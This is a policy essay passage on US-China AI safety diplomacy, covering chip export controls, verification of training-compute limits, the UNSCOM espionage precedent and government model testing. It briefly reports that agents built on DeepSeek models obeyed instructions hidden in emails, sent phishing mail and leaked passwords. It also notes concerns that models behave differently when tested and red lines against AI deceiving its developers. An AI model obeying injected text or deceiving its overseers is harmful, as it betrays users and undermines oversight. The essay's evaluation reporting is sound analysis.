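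None of these explanations would have been enough if the agreements had required significant concessions. A government can join the dialogue, say little, and lose only its officials' time. Under the published terms, it can also decide for itself whether an accident is serious enough to report. Even a Chinese official who was certain that Washington wanted to contain China would have had no strong reason to refuse. The agreements are therefore weak evidence of trust, and the incident channel is too small to be the kind of first agreement that Kydd described.

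Suspicion might have kept the agreements small, since wary governments ask for less, but Washington also had its own reasons for modesty. Bessent ruled out a pause before the talks began, and the Americans' opening idea was that laboratories in both countries should "police themselves" and share information about AI-directed cyberattacks. No public evidence suggests that Beijing turned down an American request for a binding limit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it created because they could keep disputes from escalating. That claim is reasonable for a dialogue two months old, though it concerns what the groups might do later.

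### Did the restrictions block something larger?

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, made the strongest version of the opposite argument in a 2025 essay for The Cairo Review. He wrote that American policy on AI and China "has blocked" progress towards an international regime for AI safety and would continue to do so. No rules can be accepted worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and in his view the restrictions drive them away.

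He also blames the belief behind the restrictions. Many in Washington think the first country to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most intellectual work, will gain a decisive and lasting advantage. If Beijing shares that belief, neither government can accept the other getting there first. Laboratories then work in secret with their governments, each side knows less about the other's progress, and a false alarm could lead one of them to attack the other's data centres. Triolo recalls that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that a race between the United States and China could create a "perfect storm" for safety disasters.

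The restrictions have not blocked all progress. China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after Washington tightened the chip rules, and it has since accepted the Lima statement, the dialogue and the incident channel. Triolo himself praises what was achieved in the 18 months after Bletchley, while the restrictions were in force, including the network of government AI safety institutes and the testing of advanced models. He could fairly answer that a few statements and a telephone line do not amount to a safety regime.

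The harder part of his claim is about who blocked agreement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement on AI, while the United States and Britain refused. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation, while Xi asked for coordination. Beijing risks little by calling for international rules when Washington is certain to refuse them, so these positions do not prove that China would accept demanding rules. But where larger proposals have failed in public, American reluctance has contributed at least as much to the failure as Chinese suspicion. American leaders have usually explained that reluctance by saying they want to stay ahead and spare their companies regulation.

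This suggests a version of Triolo's argument that fits the evidence better: the same wish to win may produce both the chip restrictions and the refusal of common rules. In that case, the restrictions would not be what prevents a safety regime, and lifting them would not produce one unless Washington also became willing to bind its own laboratories to common rules. Parts of the essay support this reading, since Triolo also complains that the Trump administration neglected the work begun at Bletchley because it was concentrating on export controls.

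His best evidence from 2026 is that the AI dialogue resumed four months after Washington allowed H200 sales to China in January, as one would expect if easing the restrictions made Beijing more cooperative. But Beijing barely wanted the chips, and the trade truce that began the previous October would also explain this sequence. Washington tightened the restrictions again in November, and Xi still discussed AI safety with Trump three days later.

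## Does suspicion of motives obstruct the checking of agreements?

Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed on anything that inspectors could check. A limit on the size of models either country may train would need checking, because a laboratory could gain a great deal by secretly breaking it. Each government would have to track the other's chips and visit its data centres, methods Washington also uses to try to enforce its export controls.

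### How to check a limit on AI training

Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The chips are expensive and few companies can make them, so governments can count them more easily than they can predict what a model will be able to do. Most proposals therefore limit the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

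The most detailed proposal comes from researchers at MIRI, which favours a halt to superhuman AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty with the United States and China as the first members of its governing council. Its main rules are:

- No country may allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, or further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.
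- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the site. Smaller runs need no approval.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must stand in a data centre that the country has declared.
- Within 120 days each country submits a register of these clusters, giving the location, type and number of chips and any available serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving chips.
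- A country that suspects a secret site may request a "challenge inspection". If the council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours.

The limits on training and on undeclared clusters work together. The MIRI researchers calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster of that size would be of little use for training a banned model. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. The researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s but are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. Inspectors would therefore have to look for hidden chips as well as watch the declared ones.

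Inspectors need to know what the declared chips computed without seeing a company's models or data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to do this. Security features inside the chip could record its activity, devices on the cables between chips could record the traffic, or power meters could show how hard the chips had worked. Inspectors could then rerun part of a declared job on a computer they trusted and see whether the results matched. To find undeclared chips, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence services.

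Inspectors can also check a chip's location from a distance. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the authenticated reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur takes five milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres, which rules out Shenzhen. A smuggler can't fake a fast reply, because tampering can only add delay. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, because network congestion also causes delay.

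### What already works

Some of these checks could start soon. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. They rate timed location checks as highly effective and not invasive, though the method gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They also rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but it is expensive and invasive, and inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels after the real ones had gone to China.

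Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that chip features able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, emphasise that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. So an agreement signed soon would depend more on foreign inspectors than one signed in five years, and each side would have to let the other see more.

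Distrustful governments have sometimes avoided this problem by checking from a distance. Soviet objections to on-site inspection hindered arms control during the Cold War, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and intelligence. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't count the chips inside or show whether those chips are training a banned model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can't detect chips the way they can detect radioactive material.

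### What the information is for

In the earlier payoff example, inspections cut the confidence that Beijing needed in American restraint from two-thirds to one-third. But Beijing would have to admit inspectors to get this benefit, and they would learn things that Washington could use for other purposes. A list of China's large data centres would help show whether China was complying with a training limit. It would also show American export officials where smuggled chips had ended up, and American military planners where to strike.

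Beijing would therefore have to judge why Washington wanted the information. Suppose it sees an even chance that Washington will use the inspections against it, causing a loss of 1 on the scale of the payoff example. It must then be two-thirds sure of American restraint before agreeing, just as it would without inspections. If it is certain of misuse, it should not agree however confident it is of American restraint. The numbers are again illustrative, but the example shows how suspicion about the purpose of inspections can cancel their benefit, which is to let Beijing agree with less trust in Washington.

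| Check | What it would show about a training limit | What else the information could be used for |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and data centres | How much computing power each country has | Tracing smugglers, choosing targets |
| Timed location checks | Whether chips are where their owners say | Enforcing an embargo |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips exist and work | Learning how a site is built and protected |
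| Traffic recorders and power meters | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Stealing models or business secrets |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether anyone is hiding a project | Recruiting spies |

The problem is especially serious for AI because the agreement and the embargo would both cover chips. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to ban medium-range missiles, with continuous monitoring at the gates of former missile plants, while the CoCom embargo on technology exports was still in force. Inspectors could weigh trucks leaving a plant without learning which Western computers the Soviet Union had obtained illegally. But an inspector counting chips in a Chinese data centre would learn which chips China had obtained illegally. A truthful Chinese register might contain the serial numbers of smuggled H100s, which American investigators could use to trace the sellers.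 Beijing might therefore hide chips that it did not intend to use to break a training limit, and Washington could mistake this for cheating.

American specialists openly link export controls to the verification of AI agreements. Avellar and Grunewald write that export controls are an opportunity to test methods that could later support broader AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists export controls alongside chip tracking and inspections as ways to enforce an international agreement, and assesses only whether the methods are technically feasible, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* tells American readers that chip tracking would be a key technology for monitoring an international pause and would also make it much easier to stop smuggling to China. This is a good argument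 to make to Americans who fear that safety measures will help Beijing, but it would also give Chinese readers a reason to refuse the tracking.

The double use could also help China. Baker and colleagues suggest that if Washington could verify how exported chips were used, it might replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules and let American companies sell more. The MIRI draft goes further by presuming approval for chip sales between member countries, so joining would largely free China from the chip embargo. Sales of chipmaking equipment would still need the whole council's consent, giving Washington a veto. Beijing would have to weigh easier access to chips against continued dependence on American permission to buy the machines that make them.

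### China's complaint about the H20

The clearest sign that Beijing objects to chip tracking came in July 2025. That May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips after export, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. In its July AI Action Plan, the White House called for the government to explore location verification to keep chips out of "countries of concern". The administration had just reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

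On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) describes this as an apparent reference to the Chip Security Act. The regulator also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*).

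Nvidia's denial may be true, but it does not address the whole complaint. Engineers had already shown that they could check the location of Nvidia's H100 remotely using the chip's ability to prove its identity. That does not require a backdoor or give anyone control over the chip. Remote shutdown is a separate and more serious function. For this charge, the regulator cited American experts rather than any test of its own. The bill's sponsors, trying to persuade Congress that tracking was practical, had said the technology already existed, which also gave Beijing material for its complaint.

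It is hard to tell how much suspicion drove the summons, because a security scare about an American chip also helped Beijing promote Chinese processors. But the regulator objected to a feature that a training agreement might need, so the episode is more relevant than a general complaint about containment. It is still weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a proposal for mutual checks, because the American bill was meant to enforce an embargo, as Beijing suspected, and offered China no way to track American chips in return. If Chinese officials come to associate location checks with that embargo, they may distrust the same technology in a safety agreement, but no government has yet tested this by proposing mutual checks.

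Nvidia has since adopted part of the idea. In December 2025 it presented Fleet Intelligence, optional software that data-centre operators could install to monitor their chips. An Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Security specialists told the outlet that designers could add location checks without compromising the chip or the customer's confidentiality. That may be true of the chip, but a Chinese customer would still have to trust the American company running the servers.

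The bill has moved slowly. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not comment. By 13 November the Senate was considering including the bill in the annual defence legislation, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). On 12 November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that American authorities are investigating for suspected chip smuggling to China. Foster said the scandal had increased support for location checks. The board reinstated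 Huang on 23 November.

A week later Nvidia made location checks compulsory for some customers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that certain AI cloud companies outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence to show which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia presented the change as a way to protect both American leadership in AI and national security. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reported that Huang was due to testify about export controls before a Senate committee on 3 December.

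Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, which each chip would have to verify before connecting. The Chip Security Act would only reveal a diverted chip's location, but Foster's bill would let the United States decide whether the chip worked at all, which comes close to the remote shutdown that China's regulator complained of in 2025. The MIRI draft also lists remote deactivation as a possible method, but it leaves the decision to the council, where China would have a veto. The hardware could be almost identical in both cases, so Beijing's answer might depend largely on who could shut the chips down.

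### Spying through the weapons inspections in Iraq

In 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it depended on governments for information, equipment and many of its staff. American U-2 aircraft took photographs for it. In the mid-1990s its inspectors also began listening to Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons and documents. The Iraqi units that hid these things also protected Saddam Hussein, so anyone who learned how they worked learned something about how to reach him.

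In January 1999 American newspapers reported that Washington had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence on Saddam's government. In March the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence services had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. Without telling UNSCOM, they had used it for about three years to listen to Iraqi military communications, including many unrelated to banned weapons. Richard Butler, who headed the commission, denied that it had knowingly spied for any country.

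Iraq had been accusing the inspectors of espionage for years. In November 1997 it expelled the Americans among them, and in January 1998 it blocked a team led by the American Scott Ritter, whom it called a spy. It stopped cooperating altogether that autumn. UNSCOM withdrew in December, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for not complying. When the newspaper reports appeared a few weeks later, Iraq could present them as proof of its accusations, and it never let UNSCOM return. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, under a new commission whose staff worked for the UN rather than being lent by their governments. China abstained in the Security Council vote that created the commission.

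Iraq was obstructing inspections before the American eavesdropping that newspapers later exposed, so spying alone does not explain why the inspections broke down. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to stop inspectors from photographing trucks that carried nuclear equipment. That September Iraq held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team had found documents on the nuclear programme. Iraq also denied until 1995 that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme. This concealment was one reason UNSCOM turned to intelligence methods. Iraq's accusations of espionage were partly true, but it was still breaking its obligations.

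Fear of the inspectors' purpose may still have mattered later. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stocks of chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq therefore had less to hide in the late 1990s than its conduct suggested. Possible explanations for the obstruction include Saddam's fear for his own safety and his wish to keep Iran uncertain about Iraqi weapons. The espionage probably made it harder for UNSCOM to return, but there isn't enough evidence to separate its effect from those of the bombing and of Iraq's own reasons for wanting the inspectors gone.

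China would be in a stronger position than Iraq, which had lost a war and had no right to inspect anyone in return. Scher and colleagues cite UNSCOM only as a precedent for acting against a state that breaks the rules, but for Beijing it is also a precedent for the abuse of inspections by the country that would most want to inspect Chinese data centres.

### Making the checks easier to trust

Some researchers want to build inspection equipment that neither side has to take on trust. Baker and colleagues propose using data-traffic recorders that both sides have examined and publishing the designs of chip security features. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record the data moving in and out of a cluster so that both sides could check it later. Chinese engineers could look for a backdoor themselves, which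 would answer the kind of complaint that China made about the H20. But an open design does not prove that a factory followed it, and Baker and colleagues list comparing a finished chip with its published design as an unsolved problem.

Jointly built hardware would also not limit how accurate results are used. Such a device would report a smuggled chip just as accurately as one built by Americans. Designers can reduce this problem by making devices report less. Equipment that reported only whether a data centre had stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP would be of little use to export officials or spies. Baker and colleagues favour methods that protect confidential information in this way. They also urge caution with tools that can both check and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. For the chip register, the United States could promise not to prosecute anyone on the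 basis of what China declared. It would lose some of the value of its past export controls, and China would have to believe the promise.

Inspectors from other countries might seem more neutral. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests an international AI agency that could eventually inspect only the largest clusters, under rules designed to protect trade secrets. Beijing has said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, so it might accept such an agency more readily than American inspectors. But American intelligence got into UNSCOM even though it was a UN body, and the countries with the most AI expertise outside China and the United States are mostly American allies. The MIRI researchers' draft would instead share everything the technical body learns with both governments' own verification efforts, which would build on their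 intelligence services. This removes the secrecy that discredited UNSCOM and gives China the same access as the United States, but it also guarantees that the information will reach the people Beijing distrusts most.

The purpose of the checks would be easier to believe if they applied equally to American sites. The Chip Security Act covers exported chips, and Nvidia's compulsory tracking applies only to companies outside the United States, so neither can reassure Beijing about American restraint. Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors would have to approve a supervised training run in an American data centre, just as American inspectors would in a Chinese one. Washington would have to expose more than Beijing, since the United States has far more computing power and more advanced models. The draft also allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and Scher and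 colleagues admit that this could make the agreement less acceptable if countries thought it unfair.

A veto would protect both countries from abuse but would weaken the checks. Because the council acts only by consensus, China and the United States could each block a challenge inspection of their own territory. The draft also lets a member sabotage or attack facilities in another country, as a last resort, on credible evidence that someone there is building superintelligence. It forbids using this as a pretext for regime change or seizing territory, but the attacking state decides first and the council reviews the attack afterwards. A Chinese official who remembers Iraq or Libya would probably notice that the United States, the country most likely to be accused of using such a pretext, could veto any condemnation of an American attack.

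Governments could test some of these remedies before signing an agreement. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and contests in which specialists try to defeat the equipment. American and Chinese engineers could each attack the same prototype in their own laboratories, on a cluster that held no secrets, and publish the faults they found. Neither side would have to reveal a working data centre. If Chinese engineers searched for a backdoor and found none, their result would be more convincing in Beijing than another denial from Nvidia.

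## Has suspicion harmed scientific exchange on AI safety?

American and Chinese engineers would need to meet, compare results and publish together to look for faults in the same equipment. Scientific contact between the two countries weakened after about 2016, and economists have measured some of the damage. They mostly measured the effects of American suspicion of Chinese scientists, not of Chinese suspicion about why Washington restricts chips. Their data also come mainly from before the first chip rule and cover science in general rather than AI safety.

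### Contact between researchers

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative to stop economic espionage for Beijing. Academics and advocacy groups accused it of racial profiling (Fortune, 2024), and the department ended it in early 2022. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, point out that only a small share of the cases included charges of economic espionage. Many cases involved researchers who had taken federal money without disclosing all their Chinese posts and income. A critic could call espionage a pretext for discouraging work with China, though prosecutors may have found undisclosed income easier to prove than spying.

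Aghion and colleagues compared researchers in China who had worked closely with American co-authors and had no European ones with researchers who had worked closely with Europeans and had no American co-authors. Using difference-in-differences, they found that after 2018, citations of the first group's work fell by 6% relative to the second group's, and the number of papers it published in leading journals fell by about 9%. The researchers who lost American partners did not find equally strong ones elsewhere.

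By a rough calculation, Chinese scientists published about 60,000 papers in leading journals in 2021 instead of 72,000. The total number of Chinese papers fell by only about 4%, because most Chinese research never depended on Americans. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge a similar study that found a considerably smaller effect.

American science suffered too. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, started investigating scientists with ties to China. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, examined the publications of more than 113,000 scientists and found that those who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than those with partners in other countries. According to Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, scientists said in interviews that they were reluctant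 to start or continue work with China.

Formal rules do not seem to explain all of this. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely than other students to enter American doctoral programmes. The decline included students of Chinese descent from outside China, whom no policy barred, and it began before the China Initiative. The researchers attribute it to "perceived hostility". They also found that ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States published less, but the size of that effect is unsettled, with estimates of 2–6% in the October 2024 version of the paper and 8–11% in a later one.

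In a 2021 survey, 50.7% of Chinese scientists at American universities reported considerable fear of American government surveillance, compared with 11.7% of other scientists. Of the scientists who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended work with a Chinese partner earlier than planned, and most of them said they wanted to distance themselves because of the China Initiative. According to *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), engineers and computer scientists, the groups closest to AI, were especially likely to consider avoiding federal grants.

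Fear can therefore reduce scientific contact even where the rules allow it, but these scientists were afraid of the FBI. A computer scientist in California could stop writing papers with a colleague in Beijing for that reason without having any opinion about chip exports, and the colleague might have been willing to continue.

The best evidence about attitudes in China comes from citations. After 2016, Chinese scientists cited American papers about 4–7% less, and recent American papers 10–12% less, relative to British research. American scientists cited Chinese work as often as before. Nobody had forbidden Chinese scientists to cite American papers, so American rules explain this decline less easily than they explain the loss of students. Distrust may have contributed, but scientists also tend to read the work of people they have met, and Chinese scientists were meeting fewer Americans. The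 decline did not make Chinese researchers measurably less productive.

*Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) tentatively attributes most of the drop in joint papers across all fields to fewer Chinese and Chinese-American scholars in the United States working with partners in China. In AI, the two countries kept working together for longer. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 reported that American and Chinese researchers wrote more joint AI papers than any other pair of countries, and about four times as many in 2021 as in 2010. But the number grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest rate of the period. The pandemic was keeping researchers apart at the time, so political tension can't explain the whole slowdown.

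The two governments also narrowed their official scientific ties. Their 1979 science and technology agreement lapsed in August 2024, and in December they renewed it for five years. The new version covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. American officials wanted these limits because they feared China would benefit from the research. The agreement does not stop universities from working together on AI safety, but government laboratories that wanted to test models jointly would need a separate arrangement.

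### The dispute over NeurIPS

In March 2026 a sanctions rule briefly shut some Chinese researchers out of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the world's main AI conferences. On 23 March the California-based foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook that tied submissions to American sanctions law, according to Caixin Global (2026). It barred papers from anyone on the Treasury's list of "specially designated nationals", with whom Americans may not do business, or anyone affiliated with them. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026) put the number of Chinese entities on the list at 873. According to The Wire China (2026), the relevant database listed dozens of Chinese entities, including telecoms companies and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

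Two days later the China Computer Federation asked researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of science professionals, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend. It also said that papers accepted there would no longer count as research results for its own funding programmes (Reuters, *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*, 2026). The association accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange (Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026).

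NeurIPS apologised the same day. Its organisers blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, corrected the link and said they had meant to refer only to a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, confirms that the March rule went further than earlier ones. It may also have gone further than the law required. In 2004 the Treasury office that enforces sanctions said that ordinary peer review and copy-editing were allowed, though Americans could still break the law by rewriting a sanctioned author's paper or co-writing one.

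The organisers ended the exclusion by correcting their own text, without any change by Washington. Until then, the boycott was a response to a real ban. Huawei researchers would have been unable to submit papers whatever they thought of American motives, so the dispute could have arisen without suspicion. Suspicion probably made it worse, since the Chinese associations treated a lawyer's mistake as a political decision.

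Three weeks after the apology, The Wire China reported that the fallout from the ban had persisted and that some Chinese scientists had turned down invitations to help oversee the reviewing. Jiang Nan, who teaches at the University of Illinois and had reviewed for the conference since 2020, declined this year. Some of these refusals may have come before the apology. The association's funding decision also affected people who did not share its suspicion, because students who wanted to go still had to find the money elsewhere. The conference meets in Sydney in December 2026, and the number of Chinese papers there will be a better measure of the lasting damage than the statements were.

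### American tests of Chinese models

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, he complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He was talking about limits on American companies, but Chinese officials make the same charge about US chip rules.

That September CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that the DeepSeek models had a serious flaw besides their weakness to jailbreaking. Attackers could more easily hijack AI agents built on them by hiding instructions in something the agents read, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent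 phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement by NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

The same announcement compared the models' price and performance and counted how often they repeated Communist Party narratives. Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". SCMP's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) quoted the "adversary AI" label in its second sentence. CAISI's mandate added to the problem, because President Trump's AI Action Plan had asked it to assess foreign adversaries' systems and the state of international competition, as well as security weaknesses. A Chinese engineer could reasonably take the evaluation as an advertisement for American models.

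The engineer could also check it, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and anyone in China with enough computing power can run the same models and try to jailbreak them. DeepSeek had already tested this itself. Two weeks before CAISI's announcement, it reported in its *Nature* paper on R1 that jailbreaking made its models much more likely to give unsafe answers. CAISI and DeepSeek therefore broadly agreed about the weakness, whatever Chinese readers thought of Lutnick. Beijing would find CAISI's private benchmarks harder to check, but CAISI used those mainly to compare capabilities.

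CAISI's later evaluations used plainer language, but safety had an uneven place in them.

| Evaluation | Safety result | Comparison with American models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1, September 2025 | Much easier to hijack and jailbreak | Weaker and more expensive to use |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | None reported | About 8 months behind, but cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
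| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with the British institute) | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks | Well below the best American models |

The May evaluation mostly measured who was ahead. CAISI (2026) took some care to be fair by choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results, reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores and reporting DeepSeek's lower price. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* still suggested a possible political agenda, because CAISI showed the American lead growing while an independent index showed it holding steady. Doubts about the agency's neutrality therefore also exist outside China.

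In the joint test, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached on average step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) warns from these results that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results do not show that American safeguards would have done better. Lutnick presented the findings as proof that the United States still led.

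The British AI Security Institute shows that the same tests can be presented differently. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the most recent open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyberattacks. The tested models included Chinese ones, but the institute grouped them by whether anyone can download them, not by country. This distinction is more useful for a safety agency, since an American company that releases its weights also loses control of the model.

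Congress again mixed security and commercial purposes in November. In a report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that their behaviour might differ in ways that ordinary tests would miss. Its first set of recommendations was for building an American alternative. It also found that companies were choosing Chinese models because the United States had no open model as good at the price. The security concern may be genuine, but the committee also has a commercial reason to want fewer Americans using Chinese models.

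### Chinese responses to the tests

Chinese officials answered the American campaign against Kimi K3 mainly as a trade dispute. Four days after the joint test appeared, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemony" for threatening sanctions over alleged distillation, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026). It was replying to the distillation accusation, which carried a threat of punishment, unlike the finding about safeguards.

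Some Chinese editors did dismiss safety findings because of the motive behind them. In September the magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* translated a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In a preface, which Huxiu republished, the editors wrote that the "security threats" in the report served to lobby the American state to suppress China. These threats included a DeepSeek model's score of 38.6% on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6%. That score may be accurate whatever the think tank's motives, and Chinese biologists could check it. The editors still published the argument for Chinese readers to judge, and asked them to read it critically.

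This is weak evidence that suspicion has damaged testing. A better measure would be whether Chinese companies fixed the weaknesses the Americans found, or refused to work with testers abroad. A company would have a practical reason to refuse to let CAISI examine an unreleased model, because CAISI belongs to the department that decides which Chinese companies may buy chips. If the company published the model's weights, testers could still examine it after its release, but by then they could no longer prevent its misuse.

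### Separate institutes

China does not belong to the international network of government AI safety institutes. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, held the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its members run joint tests and compare methods, so Chinese evaluators miss regular technical contact that might help them learn to trust foreign results.

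Suspicion may explain part of this absence, but China also had no single institute that could have joined when the network formed, so even a friendly network might not have known whom to invite. China presented such a body, CnAISDA, three months later at the Paris summit in February 2025. Paul Triolo, who attended the closed meeting, describes it in The Cairo Review as a network of Chinese organisations working on how to test models and reduce risks such as fraud. It is a looser arrangement than the British institute, which has its own staff and laboratory inside the government.

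Chinese laboratories test for severe risks as well. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for judging dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. If the Shanghai and British testers compared results on the same open model, they could find out whether their methods agree without sharing secrets.

Beijing has also put more effort into its own institutions. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", repeated the complaint about overstretching national security, and promised cooperation through China's new World AI Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says the organization is widely seen as a rival to American-led efforts. Rival institutions can work in parallel, but members of one may then give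 less weight to the other's test results.

### Joint statements on risk

Chinese and American scientists have kept signing joint statements throughout the dispute over chips. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, leading Chinese and Western researchers meet to agree on the dangers and what to do about them. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants set out "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, helping people make weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving its own developers. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI, signed alongside Andrew Yao. At later dialogues in Venice and Shanghai, participants called for ways to verify that developers kept to such limits.

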